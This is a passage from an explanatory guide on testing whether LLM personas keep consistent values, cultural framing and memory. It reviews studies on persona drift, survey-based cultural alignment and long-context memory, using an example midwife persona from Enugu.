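With no persona, the models gave themselves about 15 points, although observers saw almost no symptoms. As a result, the moderate persona's self-reports at turn 6 were only 1.9 points above baseline, while the observers' scores were 11.8 points above it. Judging by the questionnaire alone, the model seemed to have barely adopted a persona that was clearly visible in conversation.

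The models differed a lot in how quickly their behaviour faded. The table shows the change from turn 6 to turn 18.

| Model | High: self-report | High: observers | Moderate: observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.4 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.0 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.4 | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| GPT OSS 120B | +0.5 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1 | −4.8 | −3.6 |
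| GPT-5.1 | +0.2 | −5.5 | −4.7 |

The paper's text describes Claude as the steadiest model for the high-intensity persona, but its figures put Gemini slightly ahead. Observer ratings of this persona fell by 4.0 points when the prompt described it in prose and by 2.7 when the prompt described it numerically.

The observers' ratings may have fallen because the models stopped showing the symptoms, but Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues offer other explanations. The conversation may have moved to subjects where symptoms don't come up, and a partner who only asks bland questions gives the speaker little reason to show any. The judges may also treat long texts differently, and they agreed with one another less as the conversations grew. Because they rated everything said so far, their score at turn 18 still included the first six turns. If they weighed all the turns equally, the symptoms in the final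 turns must have faded by more than the measured 3.5 points.

The steady self-reports are weaker evidence of a consistent persona than they seem, because the models could use the persona description in their prompts, whereas the observers had only the conversation.

ADHD symptoms are behavioural tendencies, so the study is only indirect evidence about values. Someone who loses keys and interrupts people may put either family or career first. If the same thing happens with values, Ngozi would keep saying that family comes first while her advice became more neutral. The study is a reason to check for this, but doesn't show that it happens.

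### Does the persona reach behaviour at all?

A persona can fade from a model's behaviour only if it first influenced that behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested for this influence by giving 12 models either an agreeable persona or a self-regulated one (with good self-control). The models answered personality questionnaires and did a task that should reflect the trait.

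The agreeableness task measured how easily the model gave in. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. For self-regulation, the model played a card game in which it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties.

Han and colleagues then used logistic regression to test how well each score predicted whether the model had a persona. A coefficient of 0 means that the score does not help predict this. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the persona's wording, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by at least 37. For giving in to the user, the coefficient was between −0.05 and 0.32, which multiplies the odds by 1.4 at most. Results for the other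 persona were similar, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for self-reported self-regulation and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking, the latter not statistically significant.

The personas therefore changed what the models said about themselves far more than what they did. But the tasks may not be good tests of these personas, since an agreeable person can be kind to a friend and still refuse to change a moral judgement. Han and colleagues studied traits and suggest testing Schwartz's values as well, because values are related to traits but can't be reduced to them.

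Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, used tasks closer to everyday use. Five models played personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. Each persona answered surveys and single questions, wrote essays and social media posts, and had a short chat with one follow-up. GPT-4o judged which characteristics the writing showed.

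Their measure of consistency is entropy, which shows how scattered the judge's labels are:

H = −Σ P(x) · log P(x) / log k

P(x) is the share of replies with label x, and k is the number of possible labels. If the judge labels all eight replies "happy", H is 0. If it labels seven "happy" and one "sad", H is 0.54, and an even split gives 1. Replies that show neither characteristic count as random, so they raise the score. Entropy doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, so a sad persona that always sounds happy would also score 0. Reusens and colleagues therefore looked at the labels separately.

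Personas were most consistent in surveys, essays and posts, and less so in conversation. For Llama 3.3 70B, average entropy (lower means more consistent) was 0.07 for happiness personas but 0.40 for political ones. In both kinds of chat, the characteristics the researchers assigned were not significantly more consistent than those they left open. A political persona that answers every survey question correctly may therefore be hard to recognise in conversation.

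Much of this inconsistency came from the persona not expressing its views. Political views seldom came up when a user asked about music, and most people wouldn't mention theirs either. Consistency improved slightly with the follow-up question because the persona had another chance to express its traits. So a test of Ngozi's values needs messages that call for them. If she discusses recipes for 20 turns without mentioning family duty, the tester has learned nothing about her values.

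### When a gap isn't an inconsistency

People's questionnaire answers don't perfectly match their behaviour either. Self-reports from adults with ADHD agree only moderately with reports from people who know them, partly because the patients notice things that others can't see. A gap between two tests might therefore mean that the tests measure different things.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), who include all seven *Personality Illusion* researchers and one new colleague, make a version of this argument about the earlier paper's results. They point out that people's broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour, while what people say they intend to do in a specific situation correlates at about 0.47 with what they do.

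Eleven models answered both general Big Five questions and questions about specific behaviour. A Big Five item might ask whether the model is cautious, while a specific item asks whether it intends to turn cards over carefully in a particular game. Across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, close to the human figure. The best Big Five trait for each task had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07.

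This supports the objection, but in that experiment the model could still see its questionnaire answers when it did the task. When the researchers moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving in to others. For honesty, which they measured by how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive link overall. Giving the models one of 30 personas made their self-reports more stable across conversations, but it did not restore the link in any of those nine.

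*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the objection. It matched each questionnaire item with scenarios that test the same thing, had people check the match, and still found that self-reports didn't predict the behaviour of 25 models. The results may disagree partly because this study compared models with one another, testing whether those that report more of a trait also show more of it, while Kocielnik and colleagues looked at variation within each model.

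"Would you tell a nurse to turn down a promotion to look after her father?" is a much better match for Ngozi's advice to the nurse than a general question such as "Are you a caring person?" The tester should ask this question and send the nurse's message in separate copies of the conversation, so that neither answer can influence the other.

In *Stable Personas*, the high-intensity persona's self-report was 10.7 points above the observers' rating at turn 6 and 14.4 points above it at turn 18. The objection could explain the gap at turn 6, since the two questionnaires might produce different scores for the same persona. A fixed difference between the questionnaires can't explain why the gap grew, but a change of subject could, so the nurse's dilemma should be the same at every test point.

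### Stated values and actual advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, directly compared the values a model said its advice should reflect with the values the advice did reflect. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each one, a model first stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, and a judge model identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. In another version, the model reasoned through four steps before it replied.

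The alignment rate is a macro-F1 score that compares the two sets of labels. It measures how accurately the advice matches each of the three labels and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect match gives 1. The table shows the results for 500 situations.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
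| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance, but none came close to following its own stated values. Reasoning made the match worse in three of them. GPT-4o often included stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security and universalism.

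A second measure gives a better sense of how large the gap is. Rakshit and colleagues scored "encourage" as +1, neutral as 0 and "discourage" as −1, and calculated the average distance between what the model stated (v) and what it advised (a) across the ten values:

D = (1/20) · Σ |vₖ − aₖ|

Dividing by 20, the largest possible total, puts D between 0 and 1. For GPT-4o's direct replies to all 4,941 situations, D was 0.1685, equivalent to about 3.4 of the ten values being off by one step, for example from "encourage" to neutral.

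Such a step isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the researchers treated a value that the advice didn't mention as neutral. Suppose Ngozi says that advice to the nurse should encourage benevolence, security and self-direction. Reply A, which is only a few short sentences long, supports benevolence but doesn't mention the other two. The omissions would count as two mismatches, even though nothing in the reply conflicts with what she said. For a persona with short replies, a tester should count reversals, such as from "encourage" to "discourage", separately from omissions.

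The study tested default assistants on single requests, so it doesn't show how well a persona's values carry over into advice or whether they last. Still, it means some of the gap between Ngozi's stated values and her advice may have nothing to do with the persona. The tester can find out how much by asking the no-persona baseline to state its values and give advice in the same situations.

### Whose values win over several turns

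In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user argues for values that conflict with the model's instructions. They set up ten scenarios, five with a conflict between self-direction and security and five between universalism and power. Three models (Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) each talked to a simulated user for ten turns.

The researchers could steer the model towards either value in four ways. They could put an instruction in the system prompt, add reminders when a judge detected drift, change the model's internal activations directly, or change them by an amount that depended on the model's current state. They could also tell the simulated user to push for either value.

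A simple classifier was trained to estimate, from a model's activations, how strongly the model was expressing each value in a pair. The difference between the two scores after each turn showed which value the model was expressing more strongly. With no steering, the models generally favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security.

In 48 combinations, the model was instructed to favour one value while the user pushed for the opposite one. The value the models already preferred came out ahead on average in 39 of these, and it mattered little whether the instructions or the user supported it. Models could hold to an instruction against the user's pressure when it matched their existing preference, but they usually gave way when it didn't.

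An average can also hide an early drop. When a system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction and the user pushed for security, Qwen's score was 2.10 after the first turn, then between about 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Its average was still positive, so it looked as if the system prompt had outweighed the user's pressure. The user's first message was the same in every condition, so Qwen's score fell as soon as the pressure began, in the second turn.

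In another case, the user and the system prompt both pushed Llama 8B towards the value of power. It shifted towards power for three or four turns, but by turn 7 it was favouring universalism again. Disagreement with the user can't explain this reversal. Changing the activations directly kept models closer to the intended value, but some then got stuck repeating themselves.

The classifier is the weakest part of the study. Its F1 score was about 0.6, the researchers trained it on separate pieces of text rather than conversations, and they didn't check its results against human judgements. It also uses internal activations, so a change in its score doesn't prove that a user would have noticed different advice. The three models are small or old by current standards, and the prompts gave them a value to promote rather than a whole character. Even so, the results agree with those of Kovač and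 colleagues, who also found that characters drifted towards a common set of values.

The test should therefore put pressure on Ngozi's priorities from both sides. One simulated user wants to stay with her father and hopes Ngozi will agree. Another wants the promotion and should argue for it at every turn without adding any good reason for Ngozi to change her mind. If Ngozi tells the first user to stay and the second to go, she is following the user. If she ends up telling both to do whatever feels right for them, and the no-persona baseline does too, the model has probably reverted to its default priorities.

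## Testing cultural framing

A test of cultural framing checks whether the model's replies still reflect the society in the persona's prompt. When the persona Ngozi tells the nurse to stay with her father, the advice fits her values, but nothing in it is specific to Enugu, where her prompt places her. A family-minded midwife from Cork could have written the same reply. Researchers often give style, values, cultural framing and memory a single score, though each needs its own.

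| What to measure | A test for Ngozi | A failure this test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The background she declares | Ask where she grew up. | She says Enugu, then remembers snow at Christmas. |
| Agreement with a country's average survey answers | Compare her answers to a survey with those of Nigerians. | She gives the commonest answer even where her prompt says something else. |
| Conduct that follows local norms | Have a user of 80 introduce himself as Arthur, and see how she addresses him. | She shows an elder respect but says she grew up in Leeds. |
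| The language of the reply | Write to her in English, then in Igbo. | She answers in good Igbo with the default assistant's advice. |

For the test of conduct, people who grew up in Enugu should decide what a woman like Ngozi would do, because the tester and the judge model may know only the stereotype. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had people from five cultures check 100 social scenarios that a model had written about their cultures. They found 96% plausible and 90% free of stereotypes.

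### How the World Values Survey works

Most of the published figures measure agreement with survey answers, usually those of the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about religion, family, work, politics and trust that researchers have repeated in waves since 1981. They write it in English, and each national team translates it into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population, then questions a random sample of adults. In the seventh wave, the survey set the effective sample size at 1,000 for countries with under 2 million people, 1,200 for larger ones and at least 1,500 for very large and diverse ones such as China and Brazil. Together with its sister survey, the European Values Study, it reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to that study's *new dataset versions*.

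The World Values Survey has several weaknesses as a standard for language models. Teams collect answers in different ways. The New Zealand team, for example, posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland*. According to a review of Russian research, also titled *World Values Survey*, people in different cultures can understand the same value differently, so identical answers may not mean the same thing. The data are also ageing. Studies published in 2026 still use the seventh wave, which began in 2017, although the eighth began in January 2024.

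A more basic problem is that neither the Nigerian nor the British survey average describes Ngozi, a woman from Enugu who lives in Leeds. The survey samples a country's residents whatever their nationality, so she would belong to the British sample, but most people in that sample grew up in Britain. The Nigerian sample includes only people who live in Nigeria.

### Why one person shouldn't match the average

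Even if Ngozi had never left Enugu, the Nigerian average would be a poor standard for her. The usual way of scoring shows why. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measure how far a model's answer is from the answers of everyone in the country. When the options have a natural order, the distance for answer k is

d(k) = Σⱼ pⱼ · |xⱼ − xₖ|

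where pⱼ is the share of people who chose option j, and x is an option's position on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that 60% of people in a country say religion is very important in their lives, 25% say rather important, 10% not very important and 5% not at all important. These shares are invented.

| Model's answer | Distance from the country's answers |
|---|---|
| Very important | 0.20 |
| Rather important | 0.27 |
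| Not very important | 0.50 |
| Not at all important | 0.80 |

The median answer always has the smallest distance, so it always scores best. Ngozi's prompt says that she was raised Catholic. If we added that she lost her faith as a young midwife, she should say that religion is not at all important, but that answer would get the worst possible score. A model that ignored the new sentence and made her devout would get the best score.

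A character who gives the typical answer to everything is unlike most real people. If 60% of a population holds the majority view on each of ten unrelated questions, only 0.6% hold it on all ten. Training or choosing a model to match the average therefore favours stereotypes, even when each answer is believable on its own.

The wording of the prompt can add to stereotyping. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race or ethnicity and gender. The descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Garcia", or gave the background as interview answers, than when it used a label such as "a Hispanic woman". The groups were American, so the result may not carry over to nationalities, but it suggests that Ngozi's name and biography are a better start than "You are a Nigerian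 woman".

### How fragile the survey scores are

Averages are a reasonable standard for a model that simulates a whole population, but the scores can still be unreliable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind the scores on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

**Stability** means that a model's apparent culture doesn't depend on trivial details of the test. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester reversed the options between turn 5 and turn 40, Ngozi's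 answers could seem to come from a different country.

The same problem appeared when the models weren't asked about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Requiring the models to give reasons before rating had an effect of 0.770 on their preference between long-term and short-term thinking, but only 0.015 on their preference about hierarchy.

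**Extrapolation** means using a few cultural attitudes to predict the rest. The models answered a 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries, which gave each country a score on six dimensions, such as individualism. Khan and colleagues grouped similar countries using all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Agreement was close to chance with only a few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with many more, though some of this rise was inevitable because the two groupings then shared most of their data.

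Human answers followed the same pattern, so this result isn't specific to models. People's attitudes don't group neatly by country. If Ngozi gets Christmas right, she may still get funerals or family meetings wrong, so the tester has to check each claim on her list.

**Steerability** means that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. Khan and colleagues divided the average distance between models and human populations by the average distance between one country's population and another's. A ratio of 1 would mean that models differed from human populations as much, on average, as those populations differed from each other. An instruction adapted from earlier research gave a ratio of 6.14. An automatically optimised prompt, which included example answers, reduced it to 1.94.

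That is a serious failure for anyone who wants to replace a national survey with a model. It is weaker evidence about how well a model plays one person, because the human figures are national averages and the model gives a single answer to each question. Averages lie close together because individual differences cancel out, so a real woman from Enugu would probably also get a ratio well above 1.

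Khan and colleagues also showed that leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear biased. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues offered four options and no neutral one, GPT-4o favoured some countries. When they added "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

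All five models are old now, but the precautions take little effort. A tester should keep the format the same at every test point, allow a neutral answer, and repeat some questions with the options reversed. A later shift in Ngozi's answers matters only if it is clearly larger than the shift from reordering the options.

### Predicting a country and playing someone from it

Wedgwood and colleagues asked four newer models 101 World Values Survey questions in four ways, for 13 combinations of country and language. One version used the local language without naming a country. In another, the user named their country, as in "I am from Kenya." A persona version told the model to answer as if it were from that country, and a forecasting version asked how someone from there would answer.

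Their main score, directional alignment, is

alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where H is the distribution of human answers, B is the model's answer in English with no country given, and R is its answer to the prompt under test. A positive score means that the prompt moved the model towards people in that country. In the invented religion example, a model that moved from "not very important" to "very important" would score 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

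| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting did better than the persona in three of the four models and tied with it in Claude. The improvements were modest. Forecasting reduced GPT-5.4's starting distance of about 0.34 by about a fifth. Gemini's score was slightly higher, but it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

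So a model may be able to predict how people from a country would answer but answer differently when it plays one of them. This resembles the gap between stated and enacted values, but it could also arise because the two prompts ask for different things. "How would someone from Kenya answer?" practically asks for the typical view, whereas a persona could reasonably be an unusual Kenyan. The lower score for personas therefore doesn't prove that the models played them badly.

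The improvements were also uneven. All four models adjusted well on religion but much less well on questions about democracy and trust in institutions. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the necessary changes were small and specific. A test of Ngozi that relied on questions about God would therefore overstate how well the model adjusts overall.

If Ngozi gives a vague answer about Christmas in the village, a tester can open a copy of the conversation and ask the model, out of character, how an Igbo Catholic family from Enugu might spend it. A detailed and correct answer means that the model has the knowledge but isn't using it in the role.

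### When better scores make everyone alike

Developers can also train a model on survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six small models and checked whether personas from different countries still answered differently. The personas came from 14 countries and had an age, sex, region, social class, education and marital status. For personas i and j from different countries, diversity is the average of

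1 − S(answerᵢ, answerⱼ)

where S is 1 for identical answers and gives partial credit for nearby ones on an ordered scale. Multiplied by 100, the score for the real respondents was 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards, even though all of them now agreed better with the survey. Gemma 2 gained about 2 points in agreement, and in one version its diversity fell to 0.5, so its personas gave almost the same answers wherever they came from.

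The models had learned to give popular or safe answers. Llama 3 chose the most common option 41% of the time before training and 58% after, compared with 50% for people. When asked about trusting people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said they trusted them somewhat, but nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that training harms minorities, citing the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. Qwen2.5's agreement with this group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. The full results are more mixed. After training on all 14 countries, three models got worse on this group and three got better. All six got worse only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

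In persona tests, a rise in agreement is therefore reassuring only if different personas still give different answers. If Ngozi and a 25-year-old banker from Lagos give the same answers, the model is producing the same Nigerian character for both.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, try to keep the variety by starting from individuals. They turn real respondents' answers to questions about topics such as religion and authority into short descriptions of what each person values. The model answers new questions as each of these people, and the researchers average the results. Across 12 models and ten countries, this usually predicted national averages better than naming the country or listing demographic traits did. The largest improvements were for countries that models usually represent poorly, such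 as Ghana.

The answers were still too uniform, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. The simplest way to spread out a model's answers is to raise the temperature T, which makes unlikely options more likely, but this also moves the average. Their formula adds a second term that moves it back:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β · rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for option k, rₖ is the option's number on the scale, and β is the value that restores the original average. An invented example with T = 2 shows the effect.

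| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 80.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% | 2.12 |
| Higher temperature only | 13.8% | 55.2% | 22.3% | 8.7% | 2.26 |
| With the correction | 18.1% | 57.6% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 2.12 |

After the correction, the spread of answers came much closer to that of real people. But the method is for populations, and Abels and colleagues say it doesn't imply accurate predictions for individuals, so we can't use it to decide what Ngozi should say.

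One side result matters more for Ngozi: adding a nationality made a large difference when the persona consisted of demographic traits, but only a modest one when it already described the person's values. Survey questions like these mostly measure values, so once a prompt says what Ngozi cares about, they are a weak test of whether the model still portrays her as someone from Enugu.

### Conduct within one culture

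People from one culture don't all follow its customs, and a test of conduct has to allow for that. In *CCBench*, by Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), each of the 60 personas accepts or rejects a set of values from one of six cultures, and each custom depends on one or more of those values. In the Afghan profile, for instance, hesitating to ask a doctor questions depends on respect for authority and on politeness. A persona with both values follows the custom, a persona with neither avoids it, and a persona with only one is neutral.

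In this benchmark the persona belongs to the user, and the model has to adapt its health advice after reading 18 earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 adapted correctly to 51.7% of the customs that users avoided but only 6.5% of those they followed. Reading the conversations raised the first figure only slightly, from 47.3%, because the model's ordinary advice already suited people who didn't follow the customs. Even when the prompt spelled out the user's customs, GPT-5.2 accommodated only 22.2% of those the user followed. The judge model agreed with the two human annotators on just 62% and 64% of replies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

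The same problem arises when the model plays the persona. If Ngozi had dropped every Igbo custom after 30 years in Leeds, a model could portray her conduct correctly without adapting its answers to the persona. The test therefore needs customs that she still keeps and that don't appear in the no-persona baseline.

### What the language of the reply changes

Ngozi's users write in English, so she should answer in English, but a model can get this wrong. In the experiment by Lutz and colleagues, every prompt was in English, yet up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for the other racial and ethnic groups. Lutz and colleagues treat this as a stereotype of the perpetual foreigner. If Ngozi slipped into Igbo with users who don't speak it, a careless judge might reward her for authenticity.

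Language can also change the advice a model gives. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum. Eight models answered each question in English while playing a native speaker of another language, such as Korean. They also received the question translated into that language, with no persona, and replied in the same language. A program then translated the reply into English. The study covered 12 languages besides English.

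In a separate task, the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and taking a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

| Condition | Confront | Less direct approach | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Question and answer in the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

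Changing the language reduced confrontation by 5.3 points, while naming the persona reduced it by only 1.8. The personas' written advice sounded warmer, with more positive and friendly words, but it was less concrete, less attentive to the other person's feelings, and less helpful for planning what to do. One question was about a boyfriend who answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it answered in English with the persona of a Korean speaker, it told the user to demand that he take responsibility.

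The main pattern held when Won and Hu reworded the persona, kept only the best translations, or used a second judge model. They can't say which version is more Korean, because they didn't compare either with advice from Korean speakers. The personas also specified little more than a native language, while Ngozi's prompt is far more detailed.

Ngozi may give different advice in Igbo than in English. To check, a tester can send the nurse's message in both languages, with and without the persona. If the advice changes between languages by the same amount without the persona, the change comes from the language rather than the persona.

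### What happens over many turns

The results so far give little evidence about whether a cultural persona lasts. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) was an early attempt to test this, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Groups of five agents with different nationalities discussed questions such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent gave its opinion privately before and after the discussion. Some groups were told to collaborate, and others to debate and defend their views.

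| Opinions at the start | Changed after debate | Changed after collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 14.5% | 13.0% |
| One against four: the lone dissenter | 46.0% | 51.3% |
| Two against three: the minority | 43.5% | 42.5% |
| All five disagreed | 74.4% | 71.5% |

Of the lone dissenting agents that changed their answers, 88% adopted the group's final answer. In human experiments, having one ally makes people much more willing to resist the group, but an ally made little difference to these agents.

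An agent can change its opinion without losing its cultural framing, just as a Bulgarian can change her mind about Ukraine and remain Bulgarian. Baltaji and colleagues also looked for agents that swapped nationality, by searching for phrases like "As an Italian agent" in messages from agents assigned a different nationality. This happened about once in every 200 messages during collaboration, usually in reaction to a country that someone had just mentioned. It was much rarer in debates, although the paper gives two figures, 0.018% and one in 2,000. The true rate may be higher, because a search for set phrases would miss an agent that stopped sounding Bulgarian without naming another nationality.

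The paper's results don't strongly support the claim in its summary that instructions to debate made agents less consistent. Swapped nationalities were rarer in debates, and so were final opinions that nobody had expressed before (1.1% compared with 1.64%). The changes of opinion went in both directions.

Later research mostly tested whether such discussions produce better answers. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found that debate made models more accurate and narrowed the differences between cultural groups, but these results don't show whether any agent kept a persona. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) gives its agents detailed cultural backgrounds, but from the second round it instructs them to look for common ground and turn culture-specific details into general principles, so an agent that sounds less Nigerian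 by the end is following instructions rather than failing to keep its persona.

Newer models seem harder to sway. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents switched their chosen option in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. The agents shared the same context and weren't playing different nationalities, so this is only weak evidence that the old rates are out of date.

Evidence on long conversations is thin. Liu and colleagues, who studied how models pick up local norms from repeated meetings, limited each meeting to four turns because earlier work had found that personas weaken in longer role-play. The limit suited their purpose, but it means their results don't show whether a cultural persona lasts through a long conversation. None of these studies follows one cultural persona through 40 or more turns with a user and scores its background, conduct and language separately.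 *Persistent Personas?* used long conversations but didn't score culture separately.

### Separating culture from values

A model may associate Nigerian families with duty whatever Ngozi's prompt says about her values, so her culture and her values could both lead to the same advice. If she tells the nurse to stay, we can't tell which part of the prompt produced that advice. The solution is to pair each of two cultures with each of two rankings of values.

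Testing cultural framing takes four personas. The first is Ngozi, who puts family duty above ambition. The second is Ngozi with that order reversed, and she is proud to see her younger son off to Dubai. The other two are versions of Margaret, who was born in Leeds to an English Catholic family, one with each order of values. All four are 62-year-old retired midwives who have two sons and speak in short, dry sentences.

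Each persona receives the nurse's message many times, each time in a separate conversation. The results below are invented and show the share of replies that tell her to stay.

| | Family first | Ambition first |
|---|---|---|
| Ngozi, from Enugu | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Margaret, from Leeds | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The average effect of the stated values is

½ · [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.85 − 0.15)] = 0.50

and the average effect of the culture is

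½ · [(0.90 − 0.85) + (0.60 − 0.15)] = 0.25

The second figure comes almost entirely from the ambitious Ngozi. In 60% of replies she tells the nurse to stay, which contradicts her prompt, while the ambitious Margaret does so in only 15%. A stereotype about Nigerians is overriding the values stated in the prompt, and a test with only the original Ngozi would have counted the stereotyped advice as a success.

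Culture can legitimately affect the advice a persona gives. An ambitious woman from Enugu might tell a nurse, "Take the job and pay for a carer for your father," and a judge that looked only for family duty could misread her. The judge should score what she tells the nurse to do separately from the reasons she gives.

The personas also need a question whose answer shouldn't depend on how they rank their values, such as what they ate at Christmas as girls. Both Ngozis should answer alike, and so should both Margarets. Taking the family back to the village is a worse subject for this test because it is both a custom and a family duty. Margaret, as an English persona, may be so close to the default assistant that a loss of framing would be hard to notice, so adding a third culture, such as that of Arequipa, would help.

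To test for drift, the tester repeats both questions at each test point, after the same user messages. If at turn 40 the two Ngozis still give the nurse opposite advice but both remember turkey and crackers, only their cultural framing has drifted. If they remember Enugu perfectly but both tell the nurse to do whatever feels right, only their values have drifted.

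## Testing memory

If Ngozi remembers turkey and crackers from her childhood, her cultural framing is inconsistent, but her memory hasn't necessarily failed, because her prompt doesn't mention what the family ate. A memory test needs something to check the reply against, which can be the history in the prompt, the conversation so far, or the limits on what the character could know. Each of these needs a separate test.

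| What to test | User's message | Passing reply | Failing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own history | "Did you ever have children?" | "Two boys. It felt like six." | "Never had the time." |
| What she and the user have said | "Which day is my mother's operation?" (At turn 4, the user said Thursday.) | "Thursday. You told me." | "Tuesday, wasn't it?" |
| What she could not know | "How do I clear the cache on my laptop?" | "You're asking a midwife. Try someone under thirty." | "Open the browser settings, choose Privacy and delete the cached files." |

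The last failing reply fails because it is correct and helpful. A small model that doesn't know how to clear a cache might pass by accident, while a stronger one has to hold back something it knows. Making a model more capable can therefore improve the first two results and worsen the third.

The second test should include questions with a false premise. If the user asks Ngozi for his sister's name but has never mentioned a sister, Ngozi should say that he hasn't mentioned one. A persona that supplies a name has invented a memory, which is a different error from forgetting one.

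The no-persona baseline also works differently in the second test, because it receives the same messages as Ngozi and should reproduce the detail about Thursday equally well. Retention is therefore not useful here, and the tester should report plain accuracy instead.

### How a chatbot stores its past

For Ngozi to remember last month's conversations, the app has to put information from them back into the context. The three common ways to do this tend to fail differently.

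**Keeping the full history** gives the model every earlier message, but it may overlook a detail among thousands of others. In *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when it received only the relevant chat sessions, but 60.6% when those sessions were mixed into about 115,000 tokens of other chat. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Newer models do better, though a companion's history can eventually exceed any context window.

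**Summarising** saves space by replacing old messages with a shorter account or a list of facts. It typically fails by losing or changing a detail. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial chatbots that kept lists of facts about the user. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on, and Coze often failed to record things the user had mentioned only indirectly. When both ran on GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 57.7% of questions correctly and Coze 33.0%. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when given the same conversations in full.

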